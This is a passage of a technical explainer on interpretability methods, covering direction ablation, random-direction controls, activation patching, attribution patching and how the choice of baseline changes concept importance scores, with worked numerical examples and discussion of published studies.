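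This is a large effect on real answers, but Yu and colleagues trained the direction to have it. They used gradient descent to find a vector whose removal makes the model answer "No" to true statements, whose addition makes it answer "Yes" to false ones, and which barely changes its responses to unrelated instructions. The result shows that such a vector exists, but it is weaker evidence that the vector represents truth, because a direction that only promotes the answer "Yes" could meet the same requirements. Reversing the instruction, so that true statements call for "No", would help to distinguish the two, because removing the direction should then change the answer only if the direction represents truth.

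Passing this test does not make a vector *the* truth direction, because many different vectors pass it in the larger models. Yu and colleagues also trained sets of up to five perpendicular directions and ablated random mixtures of them. Ablating mixtures of five directions switched 100% of answers in Qwen2.5-7B and 97.3% in Gemma-2-9B, but only 27.1% in the smaller Gemma-2-2B.

### Random directions as a control

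Ablation can also change an output by damaging the activation, regardless of what the direction represents. The usual control is to remove random directions of the same length. Henry used this control for 17 concepts, including certainty, causation and sentiment, in 29 base models (models without further training as chat assistants) with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Henry computed each concept direction as a difference of means from about 250 pairs of texts. For each concept in each model, Henry compared removing the concept direction with removing ten random directions at the same layer.

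Across 472 concept and model pairs, removing the concept direction reduced a quantity called separation by 66.3% on average, while removing a random direction reduced it by 0.07%. In every pair, removing the concept direction had a larger effect than removing any of the ten random directions.

The control is weaker than this gap suggests. A random unit vector in $d$ dimensions has an expected squared overlap of $1/d$ with any fixed direction, because the squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.024%. Removing a random direction therefore removes almost none of the concept, and removing any direction that matters at all should have a larger effect. The concept's effect was typically more than 2,500 times the random one, but Henry does not treat this ratio as an effect size because it grows in proportion to the width of the model.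 The control does rule out the possibility that removing any direction at all would have had the same effect. A harder test would remove another concept's direction, or one that accounts for as much of the activation's variance as the concept's direction does.

The 472 pairs also exclude 21 in which ablating the concept did not reduce separation. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate from 100% to 95.7%.

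### What separation measures

Separation is the distance between two average activations relative to the spread around them:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\text{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \text{tr}\,\Sigma_-\right)}}.$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the mean activations for texts with and without the concept, and $\text{tr}\,\Sigma_+$ and $\text{tr}\,\Sigma_-$ are the total variance within each group. Henry measures it at the model's final layer.

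Separation is measured between two groups of activations, not for a single text, and is calculated without logits. The 66.3% figure therefore does not measure the share of any label's score that depends on the concept. If the weights that turn the final activation into next-word logits do not use the "certainty" direction, an ablation could make certain and uncertain texts indistinguishable along that direction without changing any prediction. Henry states explicitly that the experiments do not measure behaviour.

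Part of the reduction also follows from arithmetic. The direction being removed is the difference of means, so ablation reduces the separation between the two averages to zero at the layer where the direction was estimated. Only the amount of separation that later layers restore has to be measured. In three models, Henry ablated concepts that formed in more than one run of layers, trying every combination of sites. The deepest site was the most effective single site in 40 of 42 cases. This is consistent with the idea that an early ablation leaves the model more layers in which to rebuild the concept, but Henry did not run the depth-matched control that would confirm it for this comparison.

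Ablating at more sites did not reliably remove more of the concept. In two of the models, ablating at all the concept's sites together never did better than ablating at the best single site (0 of 26 cases), but in the third it did better in 13 of 16. The poor results may occur because the first ablation changes the activations in later layers, so directions estimated from the original model no longer fit them.

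Ablation unexpectedly increased separation for 12 of the 17 concepts in GPT-2 and 10 of the 17 in GPT-2 Medium. It did not increase separation for any concept in the other models, some of which have 12 layers like GPT-2, so depth does not explain the result. Henry does not establish a cause.

One possible explanation is that separation divides the distance between the two groups' averages by their spread, so it can rise even when the averages move closer together. Suppose that at the final layer the averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and that both groups have a variance of 100 in one coordinate and 1 in the other. The separation is $\sqrt2/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.14$. If an earlier ablation removes the high-variance coordinate, the distance falls from $\sqrt2$ to 1 but the spread falls from $\sqrt{101}$ to 1, so the separation rises to 1. Whether this happens in GPT-2 is untested,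 but the possibility is a good reason to measure the output of interest directly.

### When directions overlap

Ablating a direction removes the activation's projection onto it, which can include some of a neighbouring concept. Suppose "medicine" and "biology" have unit directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ with a cosine of 0.5, and let an activation be $z = c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2$. Let the read-out return only the medicine coefficient, so $g(z) = c_1$. With $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, $g$ is the linear function $z_1 - z_2/\sqrt3$.

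The projection onto the medicine direction is $c_1 + 0.5\,c_2$. Subtracting it leaves

$$\tilde z = -0.5\,c_2\, v_1 + c_2 v_2,$$

so the output falls from $c_1$ to $-0.5\,c_2$ and the ablation score is $c_1 + 0.5\,c_2$. For a text with one unit of each concept, the score is 1.5, although the whole output was only 1. For a text with one unit of biology and no medicine, the score is 0.5. The model has no medicine to use in this second text, but the ablation pushes the medicine coefficient down to $-0.5$ and the read-out responds.

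Ablating biology gives a score of zero in both cases, which is correct for this read-out. Only the score for medicine is wrong. Since $g$ is linear and there is no interaction, the error comes from the ablation itself, and random controls would not reveal it.

Subtracting the coefficient instead of the projection, so that $z$ becomes $z - c_1 v_1$, corrects the scores to 1 and 0. But a coefficient depends on which directions are on the list, so an analyst who has only the medicine direction will make the same mistake.

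Directions for related concepts can have a cosine of 0.5 or more. In the language model Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found that the direction for warmth had a cosine of 0.943 with empathy, 0.887 with emotional availability and 0.850 with care, while its median cosine with all the other concepts was 0.163. When they grouped similar directions into families, the average cosine within a family ranged from 0.38 (creativity and imagination) to 0.76 (cooperation and compromise), compared with about 0.07 for random groups of the same size.

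In a read-out that isolates warmth, a text with one unit of empathy and no warmth would get a warmth score of 0.943. Ablating warmth also removes most of the empathy direction, leaving a vector only $\sqrt{1 - 0.943^2} \approx 0.33$ times as long, so an output that depends on empathy could collapse. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the two directions differ by more than the error in estimating them, but ablating either one is poor evidence about which of them the model needs. For a pair at the median cosine, 0.163, ablating one direction leaves about 99% of the other's length.

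### Redundancy and false negatives

Ablation can also miss concepts that matter. Let the read-out be $g = \min(1, c_1 + c_2)$, where the two coefficients carry the same fact and both equal 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each scores zero, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Some components begin to contribute only when another is missing.

In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ring to", where the right answer is the name that appears once. Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the last token's activation at layer 9. For each of 16 names, at least one SAE feature was strongly active when that name was the answer and much weaker when it was the repeated name. By the usual standard of selectivity, these features seem to represent the answer.

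When one of these features was removed, the margin between the right name and the repeated one fell by an average of 0.67 logits, from about 3.7, on sentences where the feature's name was the answer. The margin hardly changed on other sentences. Those sentences are a better control than ablating a random direction, because they test the same ablation where the feature should be irrelevant. Removing the fifteen most selective features together lowered the average margin from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still answered 98.4% of the prompts correctly.

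Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, because the network has redundant ways to find it. The individual ablations support this quite well, since removing the most selective feature for the right name reduces the margin by less than a fifth. The joint ablation adds less support than it seems to, because the ten most selective features belong to ten different names. Removing all ten probably takes away about one relevant feature per prompt, and none when the answer is one of the other six names. If each name is the answer equally often, the expected average loss is $\tfrac{10}{16} \times 0.67 \approx 0.42$ logits, close to the observed 0.39. The joint ablation may therefore never have removed several copies of the same answer at once.

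A stronger test of redundancy would remove every feature that responds to "Mary", on sentences where Mary is the answer. It would also have to cover more of the network, because an ablation at the last token of layer 9 leaves the name intact at its own position, where later layers can read it again. Accuracy can also miss the effect of an ablation, because a margin can fall from 3.7 to 0.1 without changing the answer. In this experiment, accuracy was 98.4% after the first removal and stayed there through the fifteenth.

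A feature's activity or selectivity is a poor guide to how much removing it will lower the margin. The "Sid" feature was over 300 times as active when Sid was the answer as when Sid was the repeated name, but removing it lowered the margin by only 0.34. For the "Jane" feature, the ratio was 19 and the margin fell by 1.16. Across the ten features, selectivity and effect had a correlation of −0.56. Ten features are too few to establish that more selective features matter less, but these results are a reason not to choose features for ablation by selectivity alone.

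How much the model relies on a feature also depends on the inputs. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features remained strongly active and the model still solved the task, but the average loss from removing one feature fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. An ablation score measured on one kind of sentence may therefore be wrong for another, even if the feature still detects its concept perfectly.

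A badly estimated direction can also cause false negatives. Henry found that for Gemma-2-2B, directions computed from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.760. Ablating the estimated direction did not remove the concept, since a probe's AUROC for detecting it stayed at about 0.95. In GPT-2, the same procedure reduced the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64. It is worth training a new probe on the ablated activations to check whether the concept is gone before concluding from a zero score that the model does not need it.

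### Use without mechanism

Even a clean ablation shows only that the model uses a concept, not how. Like a complete IG score for a single concept, it depends only on the output at the two endpoints, so it does not show how the output varies between or beyond them. It also does not show the route by which the concept affects the output. Removing medicine might lower the logit for "doctor" by 1 because medicine raises that logit directly, or because medicine activates a later "hospital" concept that raises it. Ablating medicine while holding "hospital" at its original value would distinguish these routes.

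## Activation patching as a comparison with another input

In ablation, the analyst chooses the value that replaces the concept's original value. Activation patching instead takes the replacement from a run of the same model on another input, where the concept differs.

### The three passes

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model represents the landmark, we need a contrasting input, such as "The Louvre is in", and three forward passes (runs of the network from input to output):

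1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and record the output, such as the margin between the logits for "Rome" and "Paris".
2. Run it on the Louvre prompt and save the activation at the chosen layer and token.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite the activation at that layer and token with the saved one, and let the later layers compute the output from there.

The score compares the margins in passes 1 and 3. If the margin is 4 for the Colosseum, −3 for the Louvre and 1 after the patch, the patch has moved the margin by 3 of the 7 logits that separate the two prompts, or 43%.

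Overwriting the whole activation transfers everything that differs between the prompts at that point. To test one concept, we transfer only the component along its direction $v$, a vector of length 1:

$$z_{\text{patched}} = z + \big(\langle z_{\text{other}}, v\rangle - \langle z, v\rangle\big)\, v.$$

With $z = (2, 5)$, $z_{\text{other}} = (6, 1)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the patched activation is $(6, 5)$. Direction ablation is the same operation with a fixed number in place of $\langle z_{\text{other}}, v\rangle$.

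A well-matched contrasting input also removes the error that overlapping directions caused for ablation. In the earlier example, ablating medicine from a text with one unit each of medicine and biology gave a score of 1.5 instead of 1. Suppose we instead patch from a text with one unit of biology and no medicine. The projections onto the medicine direction are 1.5 for the original text and 0.5 for the other. Biology adds 0.5 to both, so it cancels when the patch takes their difference. The patch therefore subtracts one unit, and the output falls from 1 to 0. If the other text contains no biology either, its projection is 0 and the score is 1.5 again.

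### Noising and denoising

Patching can go in either direction. Noising inserts the Louvre value into the Colosseum run and tests whether the model still answers "Rome" without the original value. Denoising inserts the Colosseum value into the Louvre run and tests whether that value is enough to restore "Rome".

The noising and denoising scores are equal if the read-out is affine. Otherwise they can differ greatly, and the gap is the interaction between the concept and whatever else differs between the inputs. Noising tends to detect concepts that must all be present to produce the output, while denoising tends to detect concepts that can substitute for each other.

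The result also depends on where the patch is applied. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's original value already includes the head's contribution. Denoising the head alone has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Noising either one breaks the completion. A concept can therefore be sufficient at a late layer because earlier layers have already computed what it depends on, and this doesn't make the earlier steps unimportant.

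Like ablation, noising understates the importance of a component that has a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that backups compensate for about 70% of the lost effect, so the measured score is about 30% of the component's own contribution.

### How the contrasting input fixes the concept

Heimersheim and Nanda vary the Colosseum example to show how much the result of patching depends on the choice of contrast. Patching from an Italian version of the prompt locates where the model represents the language. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates where it represents the landmark. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" locates the part of the model that selects which fact to recall.

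Activation patching doesn't measure the importance of anything the two inputs share. If the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", patching won't find the part of the model that represents the answer as a country, because both answers are countries. A concept with a score of zero could therefore be essential to the answer but have the same value on both inputs.

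A well-chosen contrasting input can separate concepts that are easy to confuse. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used the same task for GPT-2 small as Munigety, with sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that the model relies on a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, which steers its attention to the other name. They made the contrasting input by swapping the two names in the opening sentence, which reverses the position signal. If a direction carries that signal, patching along it should make the model answer "John", even though the right answer for both inputs is "Mary".

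### Natural values in unnatural combinations

In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeat the main argument for patching from another input, that the model actually produces the inserted value. Zero may be a value that the concept never takes, so a drop in output after zero-ablation could reflect damage to the activation. A matched pair of inputs also keeps everything except the concept fixed. This makes patching a more direct test than either ablation or IG with a zero baseline for someone who wants to know what would change if a patient's scan lacked its timestamp, or if an email were rude instead of polite.

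The argument covers only the inserted value. The patched activation combines that value with the rest of the original activation, and this combination may never occur in practice. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is $\sqrt2$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The paper also proves that for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some pair of inputs has this problem. Such a box requires the coordinates to vary independently, which real concepts rarely do. If warmth and empathy always rise together in a model's activations, patching one without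 the other produces a combination that doesn't occur when the model runs normally.

Grant and colleagues also compared natural activations in language models with activations altered by three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and patching along trained directions. For each method, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

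The unnatural part of a patched activation does not affect the output if the next weight matrix maps it to zero. The worrying case is a patch that activates a part of the network that is inactive on every real input. Grant and colleagues construct an example in which each activation has four numbers, with two natural activations for class A and two for class B. One hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - z_3 - z_4)$, which is zero for all four activations. Adding the difference between the class means to the B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The hidden unit now outputs 0.5, which alone switches the classification to A. An analyst would see the expected answer and conclude that the direction works, although no natural A activation uses that unit.

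They confirm the diagnosis by moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of the two A activations and finding that the network no longer assigns it to A. That check is too strict here, because the nearest mixture, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, is the midpoint of two genuine A activations, and the network does not assign that midpoint to A in any case.

The example also depends on adding a fixed amount of the direction. If we instead use the directional formula above to copy the projection from a real A activation, the silent unit stays at zero for both B activations. Copying a real value does not guarantee this in general.

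### The dispute over subspace patching

Makelov and colleagues built a small network in which an exact directional patch activates a normally inactive unit. The network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $z = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2z_2 + z_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output, the second is connected but always zero, and the third carries the signal.

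Patching along the third unit from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and the expected output of 5. Patching instead along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, which mixes the disconnected unit with the silent one, changes the activation from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The difference in the disconnected unit between the two inputs has set the silent unit to 2, a value it never has on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because the output changes exactly as if $v$ carried the signal.

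They then found the same pattern in GPT-2 small using distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output. They trained one direction in the hidden activation of the layer 8 MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and another in the residual stream after layer 8. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden activation have no effect, because the next weight matrix maps them to zero. The table gives the average reduction in the margin between the right name and the repeated one, where 100% means the margin is gone.

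| Where | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three attention heads mainly responsible for copying the name do not read it. The residual-stream direction passes every test. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a part that cannot itself influence the output is removed, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect doesn't require anything the MLP learned.

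In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the small network, for example, it would reject the third unit's direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, even though that unit carries the signal. Removing the part of this direction that does not affect the output leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with this shorter vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

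The calculation is correct, but it uses a vector that is too short. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale it. They expect rescaling to make the result worse for the third unit, but patching along $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt5$ gives exactly 5, so the third unit passes. The illusory direction also passes, because its connected part points along $(0, 2, 1)$ too. With the short vectors both fail, at 1.8 and 2.6. Wu and colleagues are right that the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, but that is because a network with one output has only one connected direction. GPT-2's MLP has hundreds, so the comparison is informative there.

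Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. They count the MLP patch as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the position signal, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half the margin, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself. The margin seems a better measure of importance, since a count of changed answers would give zero to a component that contributes a third of the signal.

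The objection to another experiment, on recalling facts, is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction only has to reproduce one answer and would probably fail on any other fact. The experiment on names doesn't have this flaw, because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

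Interpretations of this result still differ. The MLP could contain two directions that both carry position and normally cancel out, in which case the patch has revealed one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but think it unlikely, because they argue that such directions should exist in any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Under either interpretation, 46.7% would be a misleading score for how much this MLP contributes to the difference between the two sentences, because inserting its entire activation from the other sentence doesn't weaken the answer.

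Patching the whole activation is therefore a quick check on any directional patch outside the residual stream. The source of the direction also affects how natural the patched activation is. If $v$ points exactly from $z$ to $z_{\text{other}}$, the formula gives $z_{\text{patched}} = z_{\text{other}}$, a real activation. A difference of means over closely matched pairs comes close to this, whereas DAS can use any direction that produces the right output. Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty to DAS that pulls patched activations towards the average natural activation with the same concept values. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out an active silent pathway.

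Trained directions do well on demanding tests. One part of MIB uses multiple-choice questions, which a model might answer by first finding the position of the right option and then retrieving its letter. If a contrasting question differs in both position and letters, patching in its position should produce the letter at that position in the original question, while patching in its answer should produce the contrasting question's letter. In Gemma-2 2B, on easy science questions, DAS gave the expected output in 76% of patches for position and 88% for the answer, averaged over layers. Mueller and colleagues also trained a selection of individual neurons, which reached 63% and 82%, and a selection of SAE features, which reached 54% and 70%.

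### Attribution patching

Like ablation, patching needs a separate run for each concept. Attribution patching estimates all the patches from two ordinary runs and one gradient computation.

The patch adds $\delta v$ to the activation, where $\delta = \langle z_{\text{other}} - z, v\rangle$. To first order, $g(z + \delta v) \approx g(z) + \delta\,\langle \nabla g(z), v\rangle$, so the estimated effect is

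$$g(z_{\text{patched}}) - g(z) \approx \langle z_{\text{other}} - z, v\rangle\, \langle \nabla g(z), v\rangle.$$

This estimate is the slope from TCAV multiplied by the distance the patch moves the activation, so it fails in the same way when the output saturates. For example, with the earlier read-out $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - c)$, suppose $c = 2$ on the original input and $c = 0$ on the contrasting one. Noising lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is 0 because the slope at $c = 2$ is zero. Denoising raises the output by 1, but the slope of 1 at $c = 0$ gives an estimate of 2.

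The remedy is to average the slope at $m$ points between the two activations:

$$\langle z_{\text{other}} - z, v\rangle\, \frac1m \sum_{k=1}^{m} \Big\langle \nabla g\big(z + \tfrac{k}{m}(z_{\text{other}} - z)\big),\, v \Big\rangle.$$

This is the integrated gradients score with the contrasting input as the baseline, apart from its sign and the use of projections. With enough points, it gives the correct answer of 1 for both noising and denoising in the saturated example.

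Attribution patching with IG can estimate the effect of a single patch less accurately than plain attribution patching, because every concept changes at once along the path. Let $g = c_1 c_2$, with both coefficients 1 on the original input and 0 on the other. Patching either one alone lowers the output by 1, and plain attribution patching predicts this exactly. The IG version estimates a drop of one half for each concept, so that the two estimates add up to the total drop of 1.

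MIB compares these methods on the related task of finding a small set of connections between model components that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. Each method scores every connection. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring connections, patches the others from a contrasting input, and measures how far the resulting behaviour is from the full model's over a range of set sizes. Zero is the best result, and scoring the connections at random gives about 0.7.

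Mueller and colleagues conclude that attribution patching with IG performs best overall when it interpolates between the two inputs' embeddings. Its average over the eleven combinations of model and task in their table is 0.068, against 0.075 for plain attribution patching. That lead depends on the name task in Qwen-2.5, where IG improves the result from 0.15 to 0.02. Without that combination, plain attribution patching is slightly ahead. Another version, which interpolates the activations layer by layer and needs more compute, is best in several cases but clearly worse on the science questions in Llama-3.1.

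Exact patching does surprisingly badly. On the name task, it is the best method for GPT-2, at 0.02, but scores 0.49 for Qwen-2.5. On a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known set of connections, it is worse than random at identifying them. They suggest the poor results arise because they ran exact patching on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it scores each connection separately while the benchmark patches many together. Plain attribution patching also scores connections separately, so separate scoring can't be the whole explanation. MIB tests how well a ranking selects a set of components, so a method can do well on it without accurately predicting the effect of any individual patch.

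In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested individual predictions on two models, GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions, for example by replacing "left" with "right" or an object with one not in the scene, and patched activations from the original run into the altered run. For some layers, they compared the estimated effect of a patch on the model's prediction error with the effect of actually patching.

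In GR00T N1.7, attribution patching and the real patches agreed closely, with a correlation of $r = 0.946$. In π0.5 the correlation was only 0.089, which is not distinguishable from zero. The worst errors came from reversed directions, such as "left" for "right". At four layers, attribution patching predicted effects between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real patches had strongly negative effects, down to −0.35. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they don't explain all of the disagreement. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the effects, rose from 0.097 to 0.251.

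Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that the linear estimate breaks down because non-linear effects accumulate over the many layers above the patch. They didn't test the version with IG, so we don't know whether averaging the slope would have helped. They patched whole attention outputs, and the effects of patching single concept directions could be easier or harder to predict. Even the high correlation in GR00T N1.7 doesn't show that the estimates were the right size, because the correlation would be the same if every estimate were half the true value.

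The results suggest using attribution patching to choose candidates and then running the actual patches to check them. The check should include some concepts with estimates near zero as well as those with the largest estimates. In π0.5, an analyst who verified only the largest estimates could have missed layers where the true effect was among the strongest.

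## How the choice of baseline changes the scores

Ablation, patching and integrated gradients all compare the actual activation with a baseline, and for a single concept one formula covers all three. Write the activation as $z = \sum_j c_j v_j + r$ again, and let

$$F_i(t) = g\big(z + (t - c_i)\,v_i\big)$$

be the output when concept $i$ has the amount $t$ and everything else keeps its original value. At $t = c_i$ this is the real output, so changing the coefficient to $t$ lowers the output by

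$$F_i(c_i) - F_i(t).$$

In ablation, $t$ is a fixed number such as zero or the dataset mean, and in patching it is the concept's coefficient on the other input. If IG follows a path that moves only this coefficient from $t$ to $c_i$, completeness makes its score equal the same difference in output that ablation and patching measure. Ordinary IG gives a different number only because it moves all the concepts together, so it samples the slope for one concept at points where the others are partly present too.

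The formula also works for a single direction $v_i$ of length 1, without a list of other concepts, if we replace $c_i$ with the projection $\langle z, v_i\rangle$.

### One concept against several baselines

Suppose a label's score is a sum of terms that each depend on one concept, and one concept has weight 1 and a coefficient of 1.2. The concept's importance score is 1.2 with a baseline of zero, 0.4 with a dataset mean of 0.8 as the baseline, and 1.4 with another input whose coefficient is −0.2. All three methods give these same scores because the label's score is additive, so changing the method has no effect here, but changing the baseline can change the importance score by a factor of 3.5.

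The choice of baseline can also change the ranking of concepts. Suppose a second concept also has weight 1, with a coefficient of 0.6 and a mean of −0.1. The first concept is twice as important as the second when the baseline is zero (1.2 versus 0.6), but less important when the baseline is the mean (0.4 versus 0.7).

Each baseline suits a different question. The table also includes a fourth baseline, the average over inputs that lack the concept, with an assumed value of 0.2.

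| Baseline | Value | Score | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 1.2 | What does the concept add compared with having none of this direction? |
| Dataset mean | 0.8 | 0.4 | What does it add compared with the usual amount? |
| Mean of inputs without the concept | 0.2 | 1.0 | What does it add compared with a typical input that lacks it? |
| Another input | −0.2 | 1.4 | How much of the difference between these two outputs comes from the concept? |

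Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE feature, which is inactive at zero. It is harder to justify for a projection onto a difference of means, because the origin of a layer's activation space can be arbitrary. If we add a constant vector to every activation and subtract it at the start of the read-out, the network computes the same outputs. But if this vector raises every coefficient by 3, the example's score against zero rises from 1.2 to 4.2. Its scores against the mean and the other input stay at 0.4 and 1.4, because those baselines also rise by 3.

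The dataset mean depends on how common the concept is. Suppose the coefficient averages 1.4 on inputs with the concept and 0.2 on inputs without it. If half the dataset has the concept, the mean is 0.8 and the score is 0.4. If only a tenth has it, the mean is 0.32 and the score is 0.88, although neither the model nor the input has changed. Using the mean of inputs without the concept avoids this problem but requires labels.

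For an additive label, scores against the mean average to zero over a dataset for every concept, because positive and negative deviations from the mean cancel. The average squared score is the squared weight times the variance of the coefficient, so a concept with the same large coefficient on every input also scores zero. This is correct if the goal is to explain why outputs differ between inputs, but it misses what the concept contributes to every output.

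A score measured against another input depends on which input the analyst picks. If the other input's coefficient were 2 instead of −0.2, the score would be −0.8, because this input has less of the concept than the other one. For an additive label, averaging the scores over many randomly chosen inputs gives the score against the mean, so patching from random inputs gives the same result as ablating to the mean but takes more computation.

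### When the methods must agree

With an affine read-out, the methods agree for any shared baseline, not only zero. Let $g(z) = \langle w, z\rangle + b$, and let every method use the same baseline coefficient $t_i$ for concept $i$. Then

$$F_i(c_i) - F_i(t_i) = (c_i - t_i)\,\langle w, v_i\rangle,$$

which is the score for both ablation and patching. The gradient of $g$ is $w$ everywhere, so the average slope along any path is $\langle w, v_i\rangle$, and multiplying it by $c_i - t_i$ gives the same score for IG. Attribution patching uses the slope at one point, which is also $\langle w, v_i\rangle$.

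The methods must also measure the amount of a concept in the same way. If concept directions overlap, an integrated gradients score computed from fitted coefficients can differ from the score obtained by ablating the projection, even when both use zero as the baseline.

For an affine read-out, removing concepts in descending order of their shared scores lowers the output as fast as possible, because removing any set of concepts lowers it by the sum of their scores. Kůr and colleagues describe their results as complementing a 2023 framework by Fel, Boutin and colleagues, which guarantees optimal importance rankings at the penultimate layer, where the read-out is affine. This removal order is optimal only when concepts are removed by setting them to the baseline used to compute the scores. In the two-concept example, the first concept ranks higher against a zero baseline, but replacing it with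 its mean lowers the output by 0.4, while replacing the second with its mean lowers it by 0.7.

### How far the scores are from adding up

At earlier layers the read-out is usually not affine, so the scores from ablation may no longer add up to the output. To measure the gap, Kůr and colleagues rebuild each activation from its concept coefficients, add the scores to the output at zero, and compare the total with the output of the rebuilt activation. They call the root mean square of this difference over the dataset the additivity error. They study it for the three rules mentioned earlier, here called ablation, insertion and the slope rule, with zero as the baseline. They don't include IG, but its additivity error is zero apart from numerical error because IG satisfies completeness.

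Their bound depends on how quickly the gradient changes. Let $C(x)$ be the vector of concept coefficients for input $x$, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance in coefficient space. Then for all three rules,

$$\text{additivity error} \le M \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C(x)\rVert^4}.$$

For ablation, the proof replaces the read-out with its tangent at the actual coefficients. The tangent is affine, so its scores add up exactly. Its error is at most $\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert C(x)\rVert^2$ when all coefficients are zero, and at most $\tfrac{M}{2}c_i^2$ when only concept $i$ is ablated. Summing the second bound over the concepts gives another $\tfrac{M}{2}\lVert C(x)\rVert^2$, so the total error for one input is at most $M\lVert C(x)\rVert^2$. Taking the root mean square over inputs gives the bound. When $M = 0$, the error is zero because the read-out is affine.

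In practice the bound is too loose to be useful. Kůr and colleagues tested it on ResNet-50 using an autoencoder with a non-linear decoder. With 50 concepts taken just before the final layer, the additivity error was 4.46 for ablation, 2.40 for insertion and 0.09 for the slope rule. The bound on the total attribution error, which also includes the error from rebuilding the activation, was 1,726. The decoder uses ReLU units, whose gradient jumps when they switch on, so strictly no finite $M$ exists across the jump. Kůr and colleagues estimated $M$ by sampling, and the bound varied by up to 40% between random seeds.

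The errors are more informative than the bound. As the number of concepts rose from 5 to 50, ablation's error grew from 0.87 to 4.46, while the slope rule's fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The slope rule probably does well because of the decoder's form. In a ReLU network without constant terms, the products of each coefficient and its slope add up exactly to the output, but a correct total is little evidence that each concept's share is right.

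### A test in which every true effect is known

A score built on one baseline can poorly predict the effect of an intervention that uses another. Measuring the error requires the true effect of every intervention, and computing all of these is rarely practical in a large network. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) obtained them all for flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system with about 45,000 neurons of 64 cell types. Its wiring follows the real fly's, and its developers trained it to estimate motion in film clips. A single number sets the strength of all the connections from one cell type to another. There are only 604 such groups of connections, so Dhawan could replace the current through each group in turn and record the change in output. The scores are for these connections rather than concept directions, with the current serving as the concept coefficient.

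The experiment used ten trained versions of flyvis and two outputs. The first is the model's motion response to an ordinary drifting grating (a pattern of stripes), and the second is its reversed response when the stripes swap light and dark at every step. Dhawan replaced each current with zero, with its average over held-out clips that move in other directions, or frame by frame with the current from the clip used for the other output.

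The true effects themselves depend heavily on the replacement. On average, only 6.6 of the 20 most important connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements for the ordinary grating, and only 5.3 for the inverting grating. The three rankings differ, so no attribution method could have matched them all.

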